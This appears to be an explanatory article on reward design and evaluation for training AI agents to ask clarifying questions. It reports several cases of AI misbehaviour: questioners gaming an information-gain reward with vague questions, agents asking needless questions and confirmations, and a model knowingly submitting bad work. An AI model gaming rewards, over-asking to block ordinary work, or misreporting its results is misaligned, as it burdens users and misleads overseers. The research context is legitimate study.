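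Tests with other agents provide firmer evidence. The same questioner raised average success for all five agents tested, from 23.6% to 27.0% overall. (The paper reports a gain of 3.7 points, but its results for the individual agents average 3.4.) With DeepSeek-V3.2, an untrained questioner did about as well as the trained one (39.6% against 39.7%), but it asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7. The clearest benefit of the training may be fewer useless questions.

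### Vague questions and a stricter user

Information gain measures how much the user reveals, regardless of how good the question was. The questioner in the early experiments therefore learned to ask little except whether the user had anything to add. The cooperative simulated user responded with the next part of its goal, which made the goal easier to predict, so the question received a high reward. The same question worked in every conversation and required no understanding of the task.

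Deng and colleagues fixed this by making the simulated user stricter while keeping the reward the same. The user now answers a vague question with "No, that's all" or asks the agent to be more specific. Such replies give no information about the goal, so a vague question receives roughly zero reward, and only a specific one can receive more. If the agent copies placeholder text from its own prompt, the user is instructed to reply "Who are you talking to?"

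They used the strict user only in training and tested with the ordinary one, so the improvement didn't depend on the strict user's habits. But real people sometimes answer "Anything else?" with something important. An agent trained only with the strict user may never learn to ask this question at the end of a conversation, when it takes little effort to answer.

### Removing the reply to see what it added

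In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li and colleagues reward a question for making the correct final answer more predictable. Their method, CIGAsk, calls this counterfactual information gain:

gain = log-probability of the correct answer with the user's reply − log-probability with the reply removed

Both calculations include the question, so the agent is rewarded only for what the user's reply adds. Otherwise, an agent could earn reward by putting a good guess into its question, as in "Do you mean the 2019 figure?", which would make the right answer more predictable before the user had replied.

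Another difference is that a frozen copy of the model calculates the probabilities. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained instead, it asked about 23.3% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% when they used the frozen copy. They attribute this to the reward shifting as the model changes. Deng and colleagues also used the model being trained and saw rewards rise steadily, so the problem isn't inevitable, but freezing a copy is an easy precaution.

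Information gain can only score questions that the agent asks. To teach it when to ask, Li and colleagues add a bonus that uses a label for whether each query is ambiguous:

| Query | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If the agent can't tell which kind of query it has, this bonus favours asking whenever the chance of ambiguity exceeds one in three. The threshold would be one in two if silence on a clear query also earned 0.3, so the lack of that reward makes the agent more likely to ask.

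The full reward adds the bonus, 0.3 times the gain from each question, and a score for the final answer. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial tables. One query asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, which the table gave for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", got the query back reworded, and answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

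The table shows what each part of the reward contributed. Scores are out of 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Reward in training | All answers | Answers after a question | Asks: ambiguous | Asks: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and gain | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and bonus | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
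| All three | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Before this training, the model never asked anything. Rewarding only the final answer barely changed that, even though a simulated user was available to answer questions. This supports the worry that a model that rarely asks won't discover on its own that asking helps. The bonus increased asking the most, while the gain did more to improve the model's answers after a question. Without the bonus, the model asked less often, and the share of its questions that were faulty roughly doubled. Often it wrote the user's answer itself or restated the query without asking anything.

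The full reward looks less selective given that only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. At these rates, about 61% of the conversations in which the agent asked a question had nothing to clarify. The same method worked much better with Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones, so only about 17% of the conversations in which it asked a question had nothing to clarify. Each result comes from a single training run, and the choice of model may matter as much as the reward.

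A high ask rate on incomplete requests may not show how well an agent judges when to ask. Agents trained with *CLEAT* (2026), a newer method for teaching agents to clarify, asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods in the same comparison had similar ask rates but differed substantially in how often they chose correctly.

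CIGAsk also depends on accurate replies. In one test, the agent sensibly asked which expense the user meant. The user meant selling and administrative costs, but a 3-billion-parameter simulated user replied "Research and development". Such a reply can make the correct answer less likely and so give a good question a negative reward. After training with this simulated user, the agent asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous queries instead of 87.3%, and its answers after a question scored 53.6 instead of 76.8.

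The method suits tasks with one short correct answer. A programming task may have hundreds of correct solutions, and a helpful reply might lead the agent to a good one without making the developer's stored solution more likely.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language-model judge doesn't need a list of gaps or a correct answer. *SpeakRL* describes an agent for booking hotels, trains and restaurants whose questions a judge scored for relevance, clarity, specificity, connection to the conversation and usefulness:

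reward = format score + judge's score

The format score is 1 if the agent writes its reasoning and then a question, each inside the right markers. Training raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 25.6% to 46.2% and shortened its average conversation from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, succeeded 44.1% of the time.

The judge may not be the reason for the improvement. The researchers also trained the model with DPO on pairs of conversations, one in which the agent asked and succeeded and one in which it didn't ask and failed. That version succeeded 45.7% of the time (±3.2 points), so using the judge had no measurable advantage over training on these pairs.

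This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' experiment, in which training with a judge did worse than having no questioner. But their judge did as well as information gain on shop tasks, the kind used in training, and did badly only on airline tasks. The SpeakRL agent was trained and tested on material from the same collection of conversations. Both results are consistent with the idea that training with a judge works on familiar tasks but teaches habits that don't carry over to new ones. The evidence is weak, since the drop on airline tasks was only about three out of 50.

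A plausible reason for this weakness is that the judge in Deng and colleagues' experiment saw the conversation and the proposed questions, but not the answers. It could tell whether a question sounded sensible, but not whether it would get useful information from the user. An agent trained this way could learn to ask questions that sound good without learning to identify what information is missing.

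SpeakRL's reward also has no penalty for needless questions, as the paper acknowledges. The format score makes this worse, because an agent that correctly decides it has enough information and asks nothing gets at most partial credit. A fixed rule can prevent some bad questions with less computation than a judge. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which trains a model to ask about images, measures how similar each clarifying question is to the user's original one. It adds 0.3 if the similarity is below 0.6 and deducts 0.3 if it is above 0.8, so the model can't earn full marks by repeating the user's question.

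### Rewarding questions that users can answer

A judge is more dependable when it can check a question against something. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) gave their judge the complete version of each bug report and had it answer narrow questions. Their questioner, CLARITI, sees only an incomplete report and asks all its questions before a separate agent starts to repair the code. Scoring each set of questions by the repaired code would have required a run of up to 30 steps, so the researchers looked for properties that predict success.

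First they removed different kinds of information from bug reports and measured how often the agent still succeeded. Details of the error, such as the message on the screen, were most strongly associated with success, followed by details of how to implement the repair. This order is tentative because the uncertainty was large.

The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report
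- the share that aren't generic or near-copies of other questions
- the share that the complete report answers
- the average importance of the information they ask for

The judge applies these scores in order, and a set that does too badly on one gets zero and isn't scored further. The order stops the model from exploiting the later scores. For example, suppose the report already includes the fact that a build failed with exit code 1. The question "What exit code does the build return?" would do well on the last two scores because it is easy to answer and concerns the error. But it would do badly on the first because the report already answers it.

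Because the scores are averages, an extra question raises the reward only if it scores above the average of those already in the set. This discourages excessive questioning without an explicit penalty. But unlike HiL-Bench's reward, this one doesn't favour covering every gap.

The table shows how often the repair agent succeeded on 250 incomplete reports.

| Questions from | Success rate | Questions per report |
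|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information. Its 1.2-point lead over GPT-5 amounts to only three reports, so it is fairer to say that it matched GPT-5 with fewer questions. It probably needed fewer questions because 26% of them asked about details of the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

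Even so, the complete report answered only 37% of CLARITI's questions, about the same share as for GPT-5. Users could not answer most of its questions unless they knew more than they had written. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions harm the repair agent by cluttering its instructions, because removing the answerability score eliminated almost all of the benefit. But removing it lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain a 12-point fall in success. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the fall was due to chance.

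### Choosing a reward

The choice depends mainly on what the developer knows about each training task.

| Reward | What the developer needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known gap | A list of gaps and their answers | The agent ignores the answers, or asks until it hits something |
| Information gain about the goal | The user's full goal in writing | A talkative user makes vague questions pay |
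| Gain in predicting the answer | One short correct answer and an accurate user | Wrong replies penalise good questions |
| Judge | A list of criteria | The agent learns questions that only sound good |

A developer who made incomplete tasks by removing facts already has a list of the gaps, so rewarding questions that match the list is the natural choice. This reward is also the easiest to inspect, because a person can read a question and see whether its score is right. The training set should include complete tasks, where every question loses points.

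Information gain fits long service conversations, where the goal has many details and listing every acceptable question would be tedious. It needs a strict simulated user and a separate penalty for each question. For questions about documents or tables, where the correct answer is a number or a name, CIGAsk's version is better because it credits only the user's reply.

When the developer has none of this, as with requests for advice or open-ended writing, they can fall back on a judge. CLARITI's results suggest giving the judge the complete request and asking it narrow questions, such as whether this user could answer the clarifying question, instead of asking for an overall score out of ten.

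If finishing the task takes little compute, the developer should include the final result in the reward, as Li and colleagues do, so that the agent also has to use the answers. If finishing every task takes too much compute, the developer can still run a small sample of tasks to completion at intervals during training. If the question scores keep rising while success on those tasks stays flat, the agent has probably found a way to exploit the reward.

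## Keeping the agent from asking too much

Training an agent to ask questions can make it ask too often. Needless questions have different causes, so a developer first has to find out which kind the agent asks. The table gives examples from the task of deleting duplicate customers.

| What is wrong with the question | Example | What encourages it in training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could find the answer itself | "Is there a rule for duplicates?", when the policy is in its files | Questions carry no penalty, while searching uses up steps |
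| The user can't answer it | "Which field did the last administrator use?" | The simulated user knows everything |
| The answer changes nothing | "Which office do you work in?" | Each question or new fact earns a bonus, or too few tasks are complete |
| The user has already agreed | "Shall I go ahead?", before each of 40 deletions | Wrong actions lose points, but interruptions don't |

The last kind is easy to produce by accident. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each wrong deletion and is 98% sure of each one. If the simulated user catches every mistake, a confirmation request raises the expected score by 0.02. With no penalty for requests, the agent does best by asking before each of the 40 deletions. With a penalty of 0.05 per request, it would ask only when the chance of a mistake was above 5%.

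A penalty for each question also gives the agent a reason to search its files before asking, a reason that Sun and colleagues' lazy agent lacked. To discourage questions that users can't answer, the developer can train the agent with simulated users who don't know some facts and say so, or score each question on whether the user could answer it, as with CLARITI.

The developer also has to decide whether to penalise each message, each question, or both. If the penalty applies only to messages, the agent can lose fewer points by putting many questions in one message. If it applies only to questions, the agent loses the same amount for three separate messages as for one message with three questions. A combined penalty could deduct 0.06 for each message and 0.04 for each decision it asks the user to make. The agent would then lose 0.10 for a single question, 0.18 for three questions in one message,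 and 0.30 for three questions in separate messages.

### What an interruption costs

Research on human-computer interaction gives some idea of how large the penalty should be. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems*, interrupted people in the middle of a computer task or between tasks. People interrupted in the middle took 3 to 27% longer, made twice as many errors and were 31 to 106% more annoyed.

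Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interrupted people finished their work faster, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. A developer who measured only working time would therefore miss much of the harm.

These studies predate language-model agents, and the people in them were busy with work of their own. Someone watching the agent probably loses less from a question than someone who has moved on to another task. This is another reason for the agent to ask about the goal at the start, when the user is probably still paying attention.

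A rough way to set the penalty for a question is to divide the time it takes the user by the time a correct result saves them. If a correct result saves an hour, and answering a question and getting back to work takes six minutes, the penalty is 0.1. If the result saves only ten minutes, the penalty for the same question is 0.6. The agent should then guess in the original customer example, because the penalty is more than the 0.4 that an answer is worth.

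Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also offers some evidence from coding agents. It describes a setting that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. Users at businesses that adopted it submitted about 25% more sets of code changes for review. These businesses chose the setting, so they may already have differed from the others, and more changes aren't necessarily better ones. Cutting clarifying questions might also have a different effect from cutting permission requests.

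### When approval becomes a habit

A confirmation request protects the user only if they read it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but this doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

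The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. People may be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the replacement commands were obviously dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to spot.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used each setting for different kinds of work.

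Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. In Anthropic's figures, 62% had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users may have good reason to trust it more, but frequent permission requests also encourage people to turn them off, including the ones that matter.

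This problem doesn't show up during training if the simulated user checks every request perfectly. The developer could instead have each routine request make the simulated user more likely to approve later ones without checking. The agent would then score better by saving its requests for the actions most likely to go wrong.

### High success and high regret

A success rate doesn't show how many questions an agent needed. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, therefore score the whole conversation. In their benchmark, RegretBench, each request has several possible meanings, and the simulated user has one of them in mind:

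reward = success − charge for the assistant's text − penalties

The success score is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 if it doesn't. Penalties apply when the model asks a question that doesn't help separate the possible meanings, asks one after the meaning is clear, or fails to commit to an answer in time. A penalty also applies when the user's reply is uncertain or off topic.

A planning program sets the standard. It has a list of the possible meanings and the useful questions, but has to ask to find out which meaning the user intends. Regret is the amount by which the model falls short of the planner:

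regret = planner's reward − model's reward

normalised regret = regret ÷ (planner's reward − reward for the best immediate answer)

A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than answering at once. In the customer example, with a penalty of 0.1 per question, a good planner asks one question and scores 0.9, while an immediate guess scores 0.6 on average. An agent that asks three questions and then deletes the right records scores 0.7, so its regret is 0.2 and its normalised regret is 0.67. If it asks four questions, its normalised regret is 1, even though it always gets the right result.

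Ta and colleagues tested models on ambiguous factual questions, with a cooperative simulated user and at most five rounds of questions.

| Model | Success | Average turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

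Llama 4 Scout succeeded as often as GPT-4.1, but its extra turns cancelled almost all the benefit of asking. About half of the difference in their rewards came from the deduction for text and the other half from penalties, so Scout's questions were less useful as well as more numerous.

K2-Think V2 is a less clear example of over-asking. It took about twice as many turns as Scout, but its penalty for text was 21 times Scout's, so most of its low score came from how much it wrote. The penalty is based on the assistant's text, not the user's time, so if that text includes long reasoning the user never reads, the score exaggerates the burden on the user.

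Less helpful users also led to more questions. With a cooperative user, Qwen 3.5 Flash took an average of 1.1 turns and succeeded 71.1% of the time. It took 2.0 turns with a vague user and 2.3 with a self-contradicting one, and its success rate fell to about 67% in both cases. The extra questions didn't make up for the poor answers, though success might have fallen further without them.

RegretBench treats a question as unhelpful if it doesn't match one of the listed differences between meanings, so it can penalise a sensible question that its designers didn't anticipate. Ta and colleagues also acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high, so a low regret score isn't enough to show that an agent is safe with irreversible actions.

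### Training with an adjustable question cost

Any fixed penalty will be too high for some users and too low for others. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained one model to adjust to a penalty stated in its prompt. The model could answer directly, answer several readings of the question at once, or ask one clarifying question before doing either. The reward was:

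reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words in the model's answer match the right answer. During training, α was 0, 2 or 20, and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. For example, if a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask it when α is 2 but not when α is 20.

In this self-play training, one language model plays the assistant and another plays the user. In the main experiments, both started as Gemma 2 9B, and only the assistant learned. For each query, the two models held many conversations with different penalties. A program then found which course of action, such as asking and then answering, had the highest average reward across everything the user might have meant. The assistant learned by imitating the best conversations that followed that course, and the process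 ran three times.

Averaging rewards across meanings prevents the model from learning from a lucky guess. If a guess is right for one meaning and wrong for two, the two failures count against guessing, even though the successful conversation gets a very high reward on its own.

On ambiguous and clear trivia questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when the penalty α was 0, 43% when it was 2, and 18% when it was 20. With penalties it hadn't seen in training, it asked at rates in between. Before training, the model asked more often when the stated penalty was higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same, rising from 24% to 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the penalty increased, falling from 34% to 22%.

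Training also made the model somewhat more selective about when to ask. Before training, it asked clarifying questions on 67% of ambiguous queries and 65% of clear ones, so it barely distinguished between them. After training, it asked on 40% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Some of its questions on clear queries came when α was 0 and asking carried no penalty.

The model was better at adjusting how often it asked than at choosing which questions to drop. Berant and colleagues checked how its decisions on individual trivia queries changed when α rose from 0 to 20. Only about half of the changes it made were right, and it made a little under half of the changes it should have.

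On ambiguous trivia queries, at least 30 of the 41 points gained in average reward must have come from shorter answers. The average rose from −34.5 to 6.6, but accuracy rose by only about four points. Fewer questions can't explain most of the gain either, because the penalty for asking one question every time would have averaged only 7.3 points.

An agent's developer could offer a setting such as "ask freely" or "don't interrupt me" and translate it into a penalty for asking questions. The agent would need training on the kind of tasks it will do, since Berant and colleagues tested only question answering, with at most one clarifying question. They also supplied the penalties themselves and left inferring them from a user's behaviour to later research.

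### Getting on with the work

An agent can sometimes keep working after it asks a question. For example, it may need to ask whether customer records count as duplicates when they share an email address or when they share an account number. Records that share both are duplicates under either rule, so the agent can work on those until the user replies.

Agents get no practice at working while they wait for an answer if the ask tool always returns one immediately. A developer could make the tool return a message that the question has gone to the user, then deliver the answer several actions later. The agent would score better if it found useful work that didn't depend on the answer.

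When the remaining work does depend on the answer, the agent may still be able to archive the records instead of deleting them. It should state its assumption at the top of its report, because the user could easily overlook it in a long log of actions.

The agent can also give a conditional answer. In the tile problem, the room is six metres long, its width is missing, and each row needs 10 60-centimetre-wide tiles. The agent can reply that the total is 10 times the number of rows, and that the number of rows is the width divided by 0.6 metres, rounded up. The user can finish the calculation without another exchange. This works less well when several facts are missing, because the answer can become longer and harder to use than a question.

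Tong and colleagues trained models to choose among some of these responses. They made 120,000 incomplete problems by removing or altering a necessary fact in ordinary reasoning problems, and a classifier sorted each response into one of five categories:

| Response to an incomplete problem | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Answers in terms of the missing fact | 0.6 |
| Declines to give a definite answer | 0.3 |
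| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact without admitting it | −1.0 |

About 30% of the training problems were incomplete. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 51.7 on a test of incomplete problems, where higher scores mean better responses. A version rewarded for saying "I don't know" scored 48.7, and a version trained only on complete problems scored 8.7.

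The three-point lead over the version trained to say "I don't know" is weak evidence of a better method, because the test favours the same responses as the reward. The model also kept more of its ability on complete problems, which is the more useful difference. It solved 91.5% of the complete school mathematics problems, compared with 88.0% for the "I don't know" version and 93.9% for the version trained only on complete problems.

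Shorter training runs with different mixtures show the danger of using too many incomplete problems:

| Incomplete problems in training | Score on incomplete problems | School mathematics solved | Competition mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Needless questions and refusals may explain part of the fall in accuracy at 50%, but the model also had fewer complete problems to train on, which may have contributed. Tong and colleagues don't report how often the model asked a question when nothing was missing.

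The models quickly learned to decline, but took longer to learn to ask questions or give conditional answers. A developer who stops training early could therefore mistake a model that gives up for one that has learned to handle missing information.

A developer would need to change this method before using it for an agent. The model gets the full reward for asking a question, but nobody answers, so it doesn't learn whether the answer would have helped. Asking also scores higher than a conditional answer, however much it burdens the user. If the developer deducted more than 0.4 for a question, the conditional answer would score higher.

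The low reward for stating an assumption suits mathematics, where there is often no basis for choosing a value. It suits office work less well, because an agent that archives some records and clearly states its assumption is usually more helpful than one that declines to start.

### What developers want agents to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on when their models should pause. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which generally favours good judgment over strict rules, Anthropic notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending a question while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and reversible. Anthropic asks for special caution just before a potentially destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

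OpenAI, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), also argues that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address, especially as their actions become more consequential. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision asks the model to cover the different readings of an ambiguous request if possible. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

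The revision also moves the rule about controlling side effects from root level, where users can't override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz dislikes this change but mentions Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

A new root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a training run. This matters for training with simulated users, because an agent that skips confirmation whenever it suspects a simulation could also skip it when real records happen to look artificial.

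Anthropic and OpenAI agree that an agent should do routine work without constant supervision and take more care over harmful side effects. Anthropic's guidance is more detailed on what the agent should do while waiting, and OpenAI's on who can relax the rules.

### Confirmation before irreversible actions

An extra confirmation is most justified when nobody can undo the action. Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, and the user may know something that isn't in the files, for example, that another department still uses a table that looks abandoned. Although Anthropic's automated check did much better than the testers, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

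The argument against asking users to approve more commands is that people often don't notice the danger. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed. Adding their review to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Each extra request also gives users more to read, which may make them less careful with the next one.

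Either argument can be right, depending on the size of the possible loss and how carefully the user reads. Suppose a deletion has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 50, and asking the user to confirm counts as a loss of 0.1. If the user catches every mistake, the request prevents an average loss of 1. If they catch 13.6% of mistakes, like the average tester, it prevents 0.136, which barely justifies the interruption. If they catch 5%, like testers late in a session, it prevents only 0.05 and isn't worth making.

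An agent should therefore first try to make the action reversible, for example by taking a backup. If that isn't possible, an automated check can screen the action, and the agent can ask for confirmation only for the few actions where a mistake would be very serious. Auto mode works partly this way. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

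The wording of the request probably matters as well. Users can easily approve "Allow this command?" without thinking. They can't answer with a reflexive yes if the agent states the consequence and asks them to choose, as in "This will permanently delete 1,200 customers who share an account number. Should I match by account number or by email?"

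## Measuring whether the finished agent asks at the right times

A developer can measure how well an agent asks only on tasks where somebody knows what is missing. Tasks built for training will do, if the developer has kept some of them back. The agent attempts each one in three versions:

| Version | Instruction | Someone to ask? | What the success rate shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Contains every necessary fact | Yes | Whether the agent can do the work |
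| Incomplete, alone | One or more facts removed | No | How often it can find or guess the missing facts |
| Incomplete, with a user | Same facts removed | Yes | How much of the loss it recovers by asking |

The complete version includes a user so that the developer can count needless questions. Many published tests, including HiL-Bench, leave this out.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software for 6% of the projects when it had only the client's incomplete request, 49% when it could first question a simulated client, and 75% when it had the full requirements. Asking therefore recovered 43 of the 69 percentage points lost to missing requirements, or 62%. Better questions probably wouldn't have helped with most of the 25%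 of projects that the agent failed even with the full requirements.

GPT-6 Astra scored 67% after questioning the client, the highest of the nine models. Li and colleagues didn't test it with the full requirements, so it is unclear how many of its 33 failures came from poor questions rather than poor programming. The instructions also told every agent to clarify important details, so the test measures how well agents ask when told to, not whether they would decide to ask.

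An agent can also get an answer and misunderstand it. After each conversation, Li and colleagues gave a separate copy of the agent about five questions on what the client wanted, so that the copy writing the software got no hints from them. Depending on the model, the copies gave wrong answers on 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. A simpler check is to supply the missing facts in the conversation without waiting for the agent to ask. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models, which performed slightly worse than they had with the complete instruction.

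### What the ask rate misses

An agent may be asking about the wrong things even if it asks in 80% of incomplete tasks and only 10% of complete ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

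The ask rate can also include confirmation requests. When users in the same benchmark said they wanted to review an action first, agents asked something in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. When users told the agent to go ahead, the figure was 16%. A developer should therefore label each question as a clarifying question or a confirmation request, and match each clarifying question to the gap it concerns, if any. Two measures follow from this:

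precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Low precision is a sign of over-asking, and low recall is a sign of under-asking. Trinh and colleagues' Ask-F1 combines the two, and is low if either of them is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps. One agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of them, while another asks three good questions and stops.

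| Questions asked | Relevant questions | Gaps resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% | 75% |

Both agents asked at least one question, so they have the same ask rate. Ask-F1 shows which agent people would rather work with, but if the task requires all five facts, both fail. An agent that resolved all five gaps with 50 questions could pass, yet its Ask-F1 would be only 18%. The score therefore can't replace the success rate. It also weights all gaps equally and doesn't account for how much an interruption bothers the user. If the developer can quantify that annoyance, regret is a better measure.

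The result also depends on how the developer counts repeated questions. Trinh and colleagues' formula counts a question as relevant even if the agent has already resolved the gap it asks about. An agent that asks three good questions and seven useless ones has a precision of 30%, but if it then asked ten more questions that only repeated the good ones, its precision would rise to 65%. Giving credit only for the first question about each gap is safer.

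Recall can't be calculated for complete tasks, because they have no gaps to ask about. A developer can include the agent's questions on these tasks when calculating precision across the whole test, but precision then depends on how many complete tasks the test contains. The developer should therefore also report the ask rate on complete tasks separately.

### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues' HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, applies these measures to 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Reviewers checked that each of its 1,131 gaps was realistic and hard to guess. In 42% of the gaps, a fact is missing, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. In 36%, the request is ambiguous, for example about which countries count as the Middle East. In the other 22%, the instructions contradict each other, as in a request for figures on schools in northern California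 that names schools in the south.

Many of the gaps become visible only during the work. An agent may not realise that "overall rating" is ambiguous until it opens the database and finds seven columns with similar names. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 some database tasks without access to the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% with access. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore do badly on HiL-Bench.

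The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without the ask tool and at least one model passed it about 90% of the time when given every missing fact. Every agent sends its questions to the same frozen language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which gives only the stored answers. This makes the comparison fair, but the model is stricter than a helpful colleague, who might partly answer a broad question.

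The table shows the results for the four models in the main experiment. Success means that at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Tasks | Success, full information | Success, must ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
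| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

On the database tasks, Claude and GPT-5.3-Codex had almost the same precision, but Claude resolved more than four times as many gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per task, although the average database task has four gaps. Gemini resolved nearly as many gaps as Claude but asked 6.6 questions per task, compared with Claude's 4.5.

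The drop in success makes the agents' questions look worse than they were, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently of the others. It has a 14% chance of resolving all four in a single attempt, and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. This is close to Claude's 39.3%, even though the hypothetical agent resolves most of the gaps.

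On the software tasks, Claude had the highest success rate but the lowest Ask-F1. It asked 4.7 questions per task, more than any other model, and about three quarters of them were irrelevant. A developer would need both measures to see how well it did the tasks and how much it bothered the user.

### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 records of failed attempts by cause. The GPT models usually failed because they acted confidently on a wrong belief. In a task about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it used a database column that didn't exist, even though the business notes it was given stated that the column was missing. Giving these models an ask tool barely changed how they failed, presumably because they rarely detected anything to ask about.

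Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Without an ask tool, it did this in nine of the 20 failed database attempts in which it pursued the wrong goal, invented something or knowingly handed in bad work. With the tool, it did so in eight of another 20 such attempts. Those eight are better evidence of a failure to ask, because Claude had someone to consult, but they are too few to show how common the problem is. More often, Claude explored at length without taking the step that would have finished the task.

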